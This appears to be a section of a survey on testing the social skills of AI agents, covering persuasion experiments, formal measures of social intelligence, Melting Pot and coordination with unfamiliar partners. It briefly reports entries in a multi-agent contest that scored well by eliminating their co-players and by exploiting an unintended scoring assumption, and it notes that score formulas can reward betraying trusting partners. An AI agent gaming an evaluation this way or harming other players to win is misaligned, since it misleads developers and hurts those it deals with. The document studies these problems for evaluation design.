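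The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information and ignored rhetoric. In a second experiment, people played the target with preferences the researchers gave them, and in a third they used their own preferences. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

| Target | o3, told the target's mind | o3, not told | Human persuader, told | Human persuader, not told |
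|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| Person with assigned preferences | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| Person with own preferences | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

Against the program, o3 did much better than people until it had to find things out for itself, when it did much worse. Its 6% success rate was no better than the researchers' 10% estimate for chance. It asked fewer questions per game than the human persuaders (4.7 against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5), in a game where players can lose by revealing too much.

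o3 persuaded people much more easily than it persuaded the program. People could volunteer what they wanted. When two proposals looked equally good, they could also choose the persuader's, whereas the program always stuck with its first preference. With assigned preferences, o3 asked human targets only 0.4 questions a game and still succeeded half the time. The experiments with people were small, and Moore and colleagues excluded many games because the target had not started with the expected choice. Even so, private information evidently makes a test harder mainly when the other player keeps it private, and a model that writes both parts never faces such a player.

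### Interactive tests played alone

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between grading responses and grading interaction. To grade responses, testers give the system a fixed input and judge its output. To grade interaction, they judge a record of what the system did, what happened as a result and what it did next. The system's earlier behavior must affect what it meets later, so a conversation with several turns does not qualify as interaction if the tester fixed all the prompts in advance. By this standard, the OECD's simulated teammates, which brought every student back to the same point, offered very little interaction.

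The definition covers interaction with software and puzzles as well as with people, so a test can be interactive without being social. ARC-AGI-3, which Xuan and colleagues list among large suites of interactive environments, is an example.

Even a perfect score on a test that a model takes alone provides no direct evidence about its social skill. Riemer and colleagues propose a check that helps to explain why. To test whether a game calls for adaptation to other players, the check takes the best strategy against one partner, uses it against another, and counts the points lost compared with the best strategy against the new partner. In rock, paper, scissors with partners who each repeat a single move, the average loss is 1 point a round. In a single-player game, the loss is always zero because there is no partner to replace.

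A single-player puzzle can be very hard. It may hide its rules and punish early mistakes, and solving it may take exploration, memory and planning, which are also useful with other people. But it doesn't test whether an agent can win trust, make a deal or handle other people's reactions to its past behavior. A jammed cupboard is no harder to open because Ada skipped the kitchen last week. Collections of single-player games have the same limit, however varied they are.

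General ability may help with social tasks, but testers cannot assume it does. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, a version of the Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did worse than one with 3 billion against the most sophisticated of the main opponents. As the seeker, the larger model lost an average of 13.0 points per 50-round match, while the smaller one lost 4.9. In Moore and colleagues' study, o3, a leading reasoning model when it came out, did no better than chance when it had to find out a truthful program's knowledge and preferences.

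### What these tests do well

Tests that grade responses became standard because every system gets the same questions, anyone can repeat the test, and the scores are easy to compare. Xuan and colleagues want to supplement these tests with interactive ones where interaction is part of the ability being tested, but warn against turning every evaluation into an expensive simulation. They also find that many interactive tests record everything a system does but score only whether it reached its goal, which wastes much of the extra information.

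Removing the other players also makes it easier to isolate one ability. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) has a language model forecast the moves in a game it watches but does not play, so that its own choices do not obscure how well it understands the players. Xie and colleagues used recorded matches for the same reason. In a live match, a model's moves change what its opponent does next, so two models soon face different problems, whereas a recording gives both the same history. Using recordings, the researchers found that GPT-5.4 was bad at working out what its opponent expected but good at using that information. A live score would have shown only how many points it won or lost.

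Some tests require a model to act but do not involve a full game. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) reports one such test of 28 models. The model has to decide whether to ask a teammate what is in a container. It should ask if it does not know and pass if it does, so it has to act on whether it knows instead of saying whether it does. The test is almost as easy to run and repeat as a written question, and evaluators do not have to assume that a model will act on what it can say.

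Riemer and colleagues accept that testing prediction is enough when an AI system only supplies insights and a person makes the decisions. For example, a shop that wants to know how customers will react to a higher price can compare the system's forecasts with past sales. If the shop then lets the system haggle with those customers, the shop also needs to know how the system responds when a customer threatens to leave.

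## When other players make an environment social

Testing an agent's social skills requires at least one other agent, but adding one does not guarantee that the two will have to interact. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo give an example of two agents that share an environment but have no social relationship. They also propose a formula for social intelligence and several ways to measure how much the players in an environment affect one another.

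### Two agents in two mazes

An agent that is alone in a maze and earns a reward for finding the way out is not doing a social task. If we put a second agent in an identical maze next to it and call the two mazes a single environment, that environment has two players, but neither can see, help, block or talk to the other.

The designer can still link the two agents' rewards. If each agent's reward is its own result minus the other's, the mazes become a contest in which one agent's success is the other's loss. If each agent instead receives the average of the two results, they become something like a team. In the averaged version, all either agent can usefully do is still to find its own exit, even though their rewards rise and fall together perfectly, which looks like excellent teamwork.

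Similar behavior does not show that agents are interacting either. If both agents turn left at the same moment, it is probably because their mazes are identical. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore reject measures of interaction based only on correlations or on information the players have in common, since a shared cause can produce both.

When a leaderboard ranks AI systems on separate copies of a puzzle, each system's rank depends on how the others perform, but the test doesn't measure social skill. In a social test, one player's behavior must also be able to change what another player does.

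### A formula for social intelligence

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define social intelligence as the average reward an agent can expect across a range of environments, positions and co-players. A position is a role in the game, such as buyer or seller. A line-up is a choice of co-players for all the positions that the evaluated agent does not fill. In slightly simplified notation, the social intelligence of an agent *a* is:

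Υ(a) = Σₑ w(e) Σₚ w(p, e) Σₗ w(l) R(a, e, p, l)

R is the agent's expected average reward per step in environment *e*, playing in position *p* with line-up *l*. Each *w* is a weight, set higher by the tester for environments, positions and line-ups that matter more. The tester puts the agent in every position of every environment with every possible line-up and takes a weighted average of the rewards.

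Suppose an agent in a haggling game averages 0.6 as a buyer and 0.2 as a seller. It scores 0.4 if the tester weights the two positions equally, and 0.6 if the tester only wants a buyer and gives that position all the weight. Under this definition, an agent's level of social intelligence is defined only for a particular choice of games, co-players and weights.

The set of environments and line-ups may be infinite, so a practical test has to sample from it. The tester can sample a case more or less often than its weight in the final score would suggest. For example, an unusual co-player may deserve many trials because it reveals a lot, but still count for little in the score.

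Rewards also need a common scale, or the game with the largest rewards would dominate the combined score. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo keep all rewards between −1 and 1. An alternative, described in *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence* (Insa Cabrera, 2016), is to rank the agents within each game and combine the ranks.

The original formula allowed environments with only one position, so a single-player maze could contribute to a social intelligence score. Insa Cabrera excludes such environments by requiring at least two positions and at least one co-player. But the pair of mazes meets both requirements, so the tester still needs a way to tell whether the players affect one another.

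### Four measures of influence

Action dependency is the extent to which an agent behaves differently with different co-players. To calculate it, the tester takes every pair of different line-ups, *l* and *m*, and compares what the agent does in each:

AD(a) = Σ w(l) w(m) D(A(a, l), A(a, m)) ÷ Σ w(l) w(m)

A(a, l) is the agent's sequence of actions with line-up *l*, and both sums run over all pairs of different line-ups. In the simplest version, D is 1 if the two sequences differ and 0 if they are the same. AD is then the weighted share of pairs in which changing the co-players changed the agent's behavior. If the agents or the environment are partly random, the tester has to compare the probabilities of different sequences, because two runs with the same co-players can differ by chance.

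Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that the choice of D affects what the measure means. If two players affect each other only in the first few moves, everything they do afterward may be different as a result, so a brief interaction can look like a long one.

Reward dependency uses the same formula with the agent's average reward in place of its actions. It is the share of pairs in which changing the co-players changed how well the agent did. In the two mazes, reward dependency can be high if the designer links the rewards, but action dependency is zero unless the agents can infer something from the rewards they receive along the way.

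A third measure is the correlation between the rewards in two positions, taken across line-ups. It is 1 for teammates, who always receive the same reward, and −1 for two players with exactly opposed interests. Positive and negative correlations can cancel out when averaged over all pairs of positions in a game. When three predators chase one prey, the three pairs of predators each have a correlation of 1 and the three predator-prey pairs each have −1. The average is 0, the same as if the players' rewards were uncorrelated.

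The last measure is the gain from anticipating other players. The idea is that nobody can predict a player who moves at random, so an agent that is good at anticipating should do better against a player with regular habits. For opponents, the gain is:

½ × (reward against this opponent − reward against a random opponent)

To measure anticipation between teammates, the tester adds the rewards of two agents playing together and subtracts what each earns with a random teammate. Dividing the result by four keeps it between −1 and 1. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call these formulas an approximation because anticipation is very hard to define.

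### The measures applied to the prisoner's dilemma

In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each can blame the other or cooperate with the other by refusing to. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo rescale the prison terms so that higher numbers are better. Each suspect gets a reward of 0.33 if both cooperate and −0.33 if both blame. If only one blames, that suspect gets 1 and the other gets −1.

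Suppose one agent always blames and another plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move. Each plays many rounds with a partner who always cooperates and many with a partner who always blames. The table shows each agent's moves and its long-run average reward per round.

| | Partner always cooperates | Partner always blames |
|---|---|---|
| **Always blames** | Blames every time: 1 | Blames every time: −0.33 |
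| **Tit-for-tat** | Cooperates every time: 0.33 | Blames from round two: −0.33 |

The agent that always blames acts the same way with both partners, so its action dependency is 0. Its reward changes from 1 to −0.33, so its reward dependency is 1. Tit-for-tat's behavior and reward both change, so it scores 1 on both measures.

We can learn very little about the agent from high reward dependency here, because these two partners guarantee it. Any agent gets at least 0.33 a round from a partner who always cooperates, and at most −0.33 from one who always blames. Action dependency is more informative about the agent, but it doesn't measure whether the agent's reactions are sensible, because an agent that cooperated with blamers and blamed cooperators would also score 1.

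The correlation of rewards depends on who is playing. When the agent that always blames switches from the blaming partner to the cooperating one, its reward rises and its partner's falls to −1, so the correlation is −1. When tit-for-tat makes the same switch, both rewards rise, so the correlation is 1. With only two partners, the correlation was bound to be 1 or −1, but its sign shows that the same game can be competitive for one agent and cooperative for another.

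The anticipation measure is misleading in this example. The agent that always blames averages 0.33 against a partner who moves at random and 1 against one who always cooperates. The formula therefore gives it a gain of 0.33 from anticipating its partner, though it ignores its partner. The gain comes from the partner's generosity, which the formula does not separate from predictability.

Riemer and colleagues' check from the previous section, which swaps the partner and counts the points lost, is more informative. Always blaming is the best reply to both of these partners, so an agent loses nothing by treating them alike. But suppose a third partner plays tit-for-tat. Always blaming then gets −0.33 a round in the long run, while always cooperating gets 0.33. An agent now has to find out which kind of partner it has, and it loses 0.67 points a round if it guesses wrong.

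The new partner also changes the agents' scores under the formula for social intelligence. When partners are weighted equally, the agent that always blames scores 0.33 and tit-for-tat scores 0 with the first two partners, but both score 0.11 with all three. More generally, tit-for-tat scores higher whenever tit-for-tat partners have more weight than partners who always cooperate. The weight of partners who always blame doesn't affect which agent scores higher, because in the long run both agents do equally badly against them.

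### Why coalitions need a third player

As the first section mentioned, players with opposed interests can still cooperate if there are at least three of them.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla share a flat, receive a $90 refund on their electricity bill and decide by majority vote how to split it. Ada and Ben can form a coalition and vote to take $45 each, leaving Carla with nothing. If only Ada and Ben lived in the flat, a majority would need both of them, so they could argue over the split but neither could form a coalition against the other.

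Carla can respond by offering Ben $50 and keeping $40. Ada can then offer Carla $45, which is more than her $40, and keep the other $45. No split ends the bargaining, because in any split at least one flatmate gets some money, and the other two can always do better by voting to share that money between themselves.

A player in this game has to work out who is dissatisfied, make an offer that a rival cannot easily beat, and persuade an ally to turn down the next offer. An agent could haggle very well with one person and still keep losing because nobody trusts it enough to join it.

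The measures of influence capture this only partly. If each of the three possible pairs forms equally often and splits the money evenly, Ada and Ben gain together at Carla's expense in a third of the votes. Yet the correlation between any two flatmates' rewards is −0.5, which suggests moderate rivalry between all of them. The formal framework has teams, but these don't cover alliances that pay their members different amounts or break up, because team members always receive identical rewards and cannot leave. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo extend their measure of cooperative anticipation to players on different teams who face a third team, but they leave alliances that form spontaneously to later work.

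### Five games compared

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo applied their measures to five well-known games. They formally calculated most properties of the three simpler games and estimated those of Pac-Man and RoboCup, a soccer competition for robots. They concluded that none of the five is a valid test of social intelligence on its own.

| Game | Players' interests | Reliable results | Quick to run | Main problem |
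|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Opposed | No | Yes | No cooperation |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Depend on how they play | Yes | Yes | No teammates |
| Predator-prey | Three predators against one prey | No | Yes | Skilled predators always win |
| Pac-Man | Ghosts against Pac-Man | No | No | Skilled ghosts can make Pac-Man's efforts useless |
| RoboCup | Two teams | No | No | Also tests understanding of motion |

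Matching pennies has the same structure as Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, except that players choose heads or tails instead of hiding places. The game rewards some insight into other players, since only programs that spotted patterns in their opponents' play did better than random play in a 2011 tournament. But a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against anyone, however intelligent, and a program can be better than people at matching pennies without being able to do anything else.

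The prisoner's dilemma did best on the practical criteria. It is the only one of the five in which both positions are equivalent, so the tester needs to try the agent in only one of them. It is also the only one in which players can move between competition and cooperation through their own choices. However, a single partner can make the test useless by cooperating whenever the agent's average reward is below zero and blaming whenever it is above. The agent always gets at least 0.33 when the partner cooperates and −0.33 or less when the partner blames, so its average drifts toward zero whatever it does, and all agents end up with the same score regardless of ability.

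The predator-prey game took place on a four-by-four grid and lasted six moves. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo found that three well-coordinated predators always catch the prey within five moves, however it tries to escape. Predators with better coordination than this cannot score any higher. The game can therefore identify poor players, but it cannot distinguish competent players from excellent ones. Pac-Man has a similar limit if capable players control the ghosts.

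RoboCup avoids that ceiling, because better opponents keep making the match harder. It also requires teamwork and competition, and it is the only one of the five in which players can directly limit what others can do, for example by knocking a robot over. But a robot that misjudges where the ball will roll may lose no matter how well it understands its teammates, and luck also affects the result.

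A very simple game tests too little of social intelligence, while a complex one also tests many other abilities. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo considered estimating and subtracting the part of a score that comes from spatial ability, but thought this would be very difficult. Their more practical suggestion is to use a wide variety of environments, so that the other abilities they require do not bias the average. This is a reason to prefer a collection of modest games to a single elaborate one.

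They also describe a better environment. It would have at least two teams of at least two players each, so that agents have both teammates and rivals. Players would affect one another's rewards and could influence which actions are open to the others. It would have no easy equilibrium, because if all intelligent players settled into the same obvious set of strategies, they would all score much the same.

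Even a good environment can fail if the co-players are badly chosen. In all five games, action dependency and reward dependency drop to zero if every co-player behaves identically, because changing the line-up then has no effect. Varied co-players give an agent a reason to adapt, but they cannot guarantee that it will in any of the games, since an agent could, for example, always choose heads regardless of who it plays. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*, therefore treat the suitability of a testbed as something to check before using it to measure social intelligence.

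### Choosing co-players of unknown skill

The definition is circular. A good test of social intelligence needs co-players who create interesting social situations, and such co-players will often be socially intelligent themselves. But the tester cannot know which co-players are socially intelligent without testing them first.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo discuss a way to replace this circularity with a repeated process. The tester starts with a mixed population of agents and lets them play one another. Agents that do well become more common in the next population, which then plays in turn, rather like natural selection. The result is known as the Darwin-Wallace distribution. It inspired the experiments in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, which examined how including agents of different intelligence affects a test.

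This process does not require knowing the agents' skill in advance, but its outcome depends on the starting population. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, agents that always blame earn more than agents that always cooperate, whatever the proportions, so they take over a population made up of the two. But in a population split evenly between blamers and tit-for-tat players, the blamers average −0.33 in the long run and the tit-for-tat players average 0, so tit-for-tat spreads. The same selection rule therefore produces a test full of hostile partners in one case and reciprocating partners in the other, and neither population is the natural standard for social intelligence.

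The circularity matters much less for modest claims. A tester can publish a list of ten co-players and report how well an agent did with them, without knowing how skilled any of them are. The tester needs to know more about the co-players only to claim that the test is difficult or that its results apply to other partners. Later sections cover practical ways to choose co-players and the rating formulas that estimate everyone's skill from the same set of games.

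Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also suggest adjusting the co-players during the test, starting with fairly weak ones and moving to stronger ones as the agent's level becomes clearer. This makes better use of the available games, since neither the agent nor the tester learns much when the co-players are far too good or far too bad for the agent. But agents that meet different co-players take different tests, so their raw scores are hard to compare.

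### Winning without behaving well

The formula measures only an agent's reward, not how the agent got it. An agent that cheats a trusting partner can therefore score higher than one that treats the partner fairly. In the example with two partners, the agent that always blames scored 0.33 and tit-for-tat scored 0. Most of this lead came from betraying a partner who never retaliated.

This is partly deliberate, because Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo set out to measure performance, not sociability. A successful con artist does have social skills. But a developer or customer would be misled if they took a high score as a sign that the agent is good to deal with.

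An agent that meets the same partners repeatedly may earn more reward by being honest and cooperative. Tit-for-tat, for example, does well when enough of its partners reciprocate. But this depends on the partners noticing what the agent does and being able to respond. A test with forgetful or unconditionally trusting co-players rewards exploitation, though the tester may not intend it to.

One partial remedy is to report the co-players' rewards next to the agent's own. The figures below use the original two partners and equal weights.

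| | Agent's average reward | Partners' average reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Always blames** | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 0 | 0 |

The second column shows how much worse the partners did because of the blamer's success. The tester can then decide which agent is better, depending on how much they care about the partners.

Another remedy is to reward the agent for how the whole group does. Insa Cabrera tried this in a prisoner's dilemma with three players. If all three stay silent, each gets 7 points. If one betrays the others, it gets 9 and they get 3 each, so the group's average falls from 7 to 5. In one version, the three players formed a single team, and each received the team's average score.

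Four of the players were simple programs that learn by trial and error. They differed only in what they were trained to increase: their own points, their team's average, the points of their team's worst-off member, or their lead over players in other teams. A fifth player moved at random. After training, the programs trained to increase the team's average or the points of its worst-off member scored far higher than the rest. The two trained to increase their own points or their lead did worse than the random player.

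Sharing the reward therefore did penalize betrayal. But an agent can score badly either because it is bad at dealing with others or because it is pursuing a different goal from the one the tester is scoring. The four learning programs in this experiment had the same capacity to learn, and the selfish ones scored badly for the second reason.

Neither remedy deals with dishonesty that leaves the rewards unchanged. Ada might persuade Carla to swap chores by noticing that Carla works late on Tuesdays and offering her the kitchen instead of the bins, or by falsely telling her that the landlord demanded the swap. All three flatmates end up with the same chores either way, so any formula based on those outcomes gives Ada the same score. To distinguish the two cases, the tester has to check what Ada said and whether it was true. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their measures provide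 no information about misleading opponents and do not cover communication between teammates.

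## Choosing the co-players

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects can score higher than tit-for-tat or only match it, depending on which partners the tester supplies. Scores also depend on the partners in more complex games. Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021 and expanded in 2022, is one of the most thorough attempts to supply co-players systematically, and its results show how much an agent's score can change when its co-players do.

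### How a Melting Pot test works

Melting Pot is for agents that learn by trial and error in small two-dimensional worlds. Leibo and colleagues call the map, objects and rules, but not the players, a substrate. The original substrates take between two and sixteen players, who see only the nearby part of the map and have to discover the rules themselves.

A developer gets unlimited access to the substrate and can train a group of agents there by any method. In the 2021 experiments, each group had as many agents as the game had players, and each agent trained for a billion steps.

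The test's makers separately train a background population, the co-players that the evaluated agents will meet. They decide how a co-player should behave, then reward it for behaving that way. For more complicated behavior, they train several simple habits and join them with a short script, such as "clean only while somebody else is cleaning". They test each candidate in 10 to 30 games and reject those that don't behave as intended.

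This method can even supply partners for testing skills that agents have not yet learned. In one game, two players have to guard the two entrances to a room full of apple trees and trust each other not to strip the trees bare. Because such trust was very hard to train, Leibo and colleagues penalized the co-players during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. This produced a partner that guards one door and picks apples from one side. An agent that understands trust can rely on this partner, even though the partner doesn't understand trust itself. A useful co-player therefore doesn't have to be socially intelligent, which avoids part of the circularity described in the last section.

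A scenario is a substrate plus a background population. The evaluated agents never train in it, and they cannot update what they have learned during the test. The tester fills each of their places by drawing at random from the evaluated group, so the group cannot count on its best cleaner being there. The score is the evaluated agents' average reward:

score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) ÷ m

Here *m* is the number of evaluated agents in the game, and each *r* is one agent's expected total reward. If three evaluated agents collect 200, 300 and 340 points, the score is their average, 280. Their co-players' points don't count. To compare scenarios, Leibo and colleagues rescale the scores so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. Usually the worst is an agent that acts at random and the best is one that trained on the test scenario.

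Melting Pot tests agents both as a minority and as the majority, since a maker of self-driving cars, for example, cannot know whether its cars will be a small part of the traffic or most of it. In "visitor" scenarios, the evaluated agents are the minority and often have to fit in with the majority's habits. In "resident" scenarios, they are the majority, and their own way of cooperating has to keep working when a few unfamiliar players are present. Another check fills every place with copies of one agent to find out what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

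### An orchard and a dirty river

Clean Up is a Melting Pot game for seven players, who get 1 point for each apple they collect. The apples grow in an orchard near a river that steadily fills with pollution. They grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and stop growing when pollution passes a certain level. Any player can clean the river, but has to leave the orchard to do it and earns no points for it.

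The table gives the average points per evaluated agent. The first two columns are for groups that trained with V-MPO, a general-purpose learning algorithm. Agents in one group learned from their own points, and agents in the other learned from the group's average. The last column is for agents that trained on the test scenario and learned from their own points.

| Who is playing | Trained for own points | Trained for group average | Trained on the scenario |
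|---|---|---|---|
| The training group alone | 0.0 | 188.6 | – |
| 3 evaluated agents and 4 co-players that mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |
| 4 evaluated agents and 3 co-players that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| 6 evaluated agents and 1 co-player that cleans if another player does | 65.8 | 250.5 | 160.3 |
| 7 copies of one evaluated agent | 0.9 | 13.5 | – |

The self-interested agents scored no points when they played only with each other, because each was better off leaving the cleaning to someone else. The same agents, with no further training, averaged 280.5 points when four co-players did the cleaning. A tester who ran only the second scenario would have thought them quite capable.

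The agents that trained for the group's average did better in every row, but their score also fell sharply, from 188.6 in training to 13.5 when seven copies of one agent played together. Some agents had probably specialized in cleaning and others in eating, which works only when the group has the right mix of the two.

### Good training scores and poor results with strangers

In most other games, training agents for the group's average score made them do worse with unfamiliar co-players. In the stag hunt, for example, two players who both choose stag get 4 points each. A player who chooses hare gets 2 points whatever the other does, and a player who chooses stag alone gets nothing. Agents trained for the group's average with an algorithm called OPRE scored 41.6 among themselves, while self-interested OPRE agents scored 29.5. But when one evaluated agent joined seven co-players that mostly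 chose hare, the self-interested agent scored 26.4 and the group-trained agent scored 2.4.

Leibo and colleagues explain that the agents trained for the group had learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative players could exploit them. This can't be the whole explanation, because these agents also did worse among seven co-players that mostly chose stag, by 16.4 to 34.1.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and let players in the same game have different roles. The simplest of the three algorithms moved from last to first in the ranking. Agapiou and colleagues think it gained most from a new component that keeps rewards on a common scale. V-MPO had already used this component in 2021. The ranking of social learning methods had therefore apparently depended on a technical detail that has little to do with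 other players.

In several games, including the cooking ones, all the trained groups scored close to random. In one cooking scenario, where the evaluated agent joined competent cooks, an agent that acted at random did better than any trained agent. It stayed out of the cooks' way, while the trained agents interfered. In the 2021 results for a kitchen with a counter that nobody could cross, every group scored 0 in training, yet single agents from those groups averaged between 125 and 212 points when they joined three competent cooks. The cooks earn most of the points in such a scenario, so a high score means little unless it is compared with the random agent's score.

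Some studies use Melting Pot without testing agents with unfamiliar co-players. *CoDreamer* (2024) used four of its games but left out these co-players because it was studying cooperation within a group that had trained together. Such results don't show how the agents would treat anyone outside the group.

### A contest won by hard-coded programs

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that drew more than 600 participants. Teams submitted agents for four games, including Clean Up and a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The organizers kept 51 test scenarios secret. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 beat the best earlier algorithm.

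The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learning. Its makers wrote a separate set for each game, including a way to tell their own agents from the co-players, and refined the rules by watching how they performed. The organizers had assumed that entries would not exploit the difference between their own agents and the co-players, but this one did.

Many high-scoring entries left their co-players with low rewards. In one video, two evaluated agents eliminated the only co-player, then divided the territory between themselves. The contest was meant to reward cooperation with strangers, but its score counted only the evaluated agents' points, so agents could score well by eliminating their co-players.

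*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the results. The organizers had labeled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues used each entry's scores in the scenarios that required an ability to estimate the probability that the entry had it. They also estimated how well each entry did in scenarios that did not require these abilities.

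High-ranking entries outperformed the others mainly in scenarios that required no social ability. Some lower-ranking entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. These estimates are rough because some labels applied to only a few scenarios and the method predicted several entries' scores poorly. Still, together with the videos, they are good evidence that the ranking did not measure cooperation with strangers very well.

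Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used more varied scenarios, ranked teams separately on each game and counted the co-players' welfare. The successor, *The Concordia Contest*, uses language models that interact through text.

### Why agents that train together develop private conventions

In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. In cross-play, its partners were made independently. An agent can do very well in self-play and very badly in cross-play, even when all the players have the same goal.

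Researchers often study this problem with two cooperative games. One is Overcooked, in which players control cooks in a cramped kitchen. In the version that *CooT* (2025) gave to human participants, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve it. Because the cooks cannot stand in the same spot, one who always walks clockwise around a counter works smoothly with a partner who does the same, but keeps bumping into a partner who walks the other way.

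In the card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's hand except their own. They work together to lay out colored, numbered cards in order, using a limited number of hints. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) explains that strategies often rely on arbitrary signals. For example, a hint about a red card could mean "play this now" to one pair of players and "keep this" to another.

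*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) uses a smaller game that makes the problem easy to calculate. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob by turning a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that he can see the animal. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward.

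A pair that trains together soon learns that using the light loses no points. It might settle on "on means cat" or "on means dog", and either convention earns 10 points every time. But if two agents come from separate training runs, each equally likely to produce either convention, they have a 50% chance of agreeing and earning 10 points and a 50% chance of disagreeing and losing 10. Their average score is 0, when removing the wall would have guaranteed them 5 points.

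Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard formula. If J(a, b) is the expected score when agent *a* takes the first role and agent *b* the second, then

cross-play score = ½ × [J(a, b) + J(b, a)]

The average self-play score minus the average cross-play score shows how much the agents depend on private conventions. This difference is 10 points in the example. An agent that removes the wall has a difference of 0, but its self-play score is only half as high.

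In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues tested agents trained with a leading method on Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25. The agents averaged about 24 points in self-play but only about 2.5 with partners from other runs of the same method.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, stops agents from relying on labels that could be swapped without changing the game. In the game with the light, this means randomly swapping the meanings of "on" and "off" for one player during training. Signaling with the light then gains no points on average, so the agents learn to remove the wall. In Hanabi, Other-Play and an additional training task raised the average score with partners from other training runs to about 22. In a small test with people, Other-Play agents averaged about 16 points, compared with about 9 for the earlier agents.

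These cross-play partners came from the same program with different random starting points, so they were not complete strangers. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this makes the test too easy. They built 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in technical details, as if separate teams had written them, and discarded the 11 that played poorly even in self-play. In a cooperative game called Yokai, the remaining agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The simpler same-program test therefore seems adequate for teams that agree to use Other-Play, at least in this game. It does not measure how well agents play with partners whose developers have never heard of Other-Play.

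Another method, off-belief learning, trains agents to treat a partner's past moves as if they had been random, which prevents the agents from reading hidden meanings into them. Hayler and colleagues point out that these agents also ignore useful conventions that develop during a game.

Most of this research uses pairs. Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, extended Overcooked to larger groups and tested teams of two, three and five cooks, some of them unfamiliar to the others. Agents trained with their method, N-XPlay, were better than agents trained with self-play at balancing cooperation with their own team and with the unfamiliar cooks.

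### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models might avoid private conventions because they were all trained on much of the same human text. Some preliminary evidence for this comes from Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four o4-minis scored between the two, with no sign of the collapse seen in earlier agents. The evidence covers only one pair of models, neither of them recent.

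Hayler and colleagues found less encouraging results when different models played the game with the cat and the dog. The models averaged well below the safe 5 points, even though the instructions told them to aim for a high score with other agents. Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention, then chose "on means cat" as the usual one. GPT-5.2 decided that the natural convention was "on means dog". Both noticed that they could signal, but neither seriously considered that the other might read the signal differently.

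Gemini 3 Pro used its convention consistently, so it did well when paired with itself. Most other models were inconsistent even when paired with themselves. GPT-5.2, for example, removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall about 5% of the time and turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information.

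The models also wrote programs to play both roles, and separate programs from the same model often clashed. Many programs relied on alphabetical order, which put "cat" before "dog". This fails if one program puts "off" first and another puts "on" first. It would also fail between languages, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

More capable models did not reliably do better. The small Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning did make Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often.

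Hayler and colleagues' remedy is to give every agent a short set of written principles. Agents following them should reject any plan that depends on a signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed, or on roles that two identical players could swap. With these principles in their instructions, the models consistently removed the wall. Across nine small games, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six and GPT-5.2 in five.

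But the principles can make agents too cautious. In games where players could have worked out a convention as they went along, the agents kept choosing the safe option. The remedy also depends on developers agreeing on the text of the principles. A tester who gives the principles to all the players measures how well they follow shared rules. This is useful, but following shared rules is easier than dealing with a partner who has never seen them.

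### Faults in the supplied co-players

The simplest fault is that co-players stay the same. Once developers know how they behave, they can write a specific response to each one, as the winner of the Melting Pot contest did for each game. Keeping the co-players secret makes this harder. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained Hanabi partners to imitate people and kept them on a controlled server, so that developers can play with them but not inspect them. Secrecy has limits, however. In the Melting Pot contest, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 secret scenarios for ten days and could adjust their agents in response. The organizers also suspected that the secret scenarios resembled the public ones too closely.

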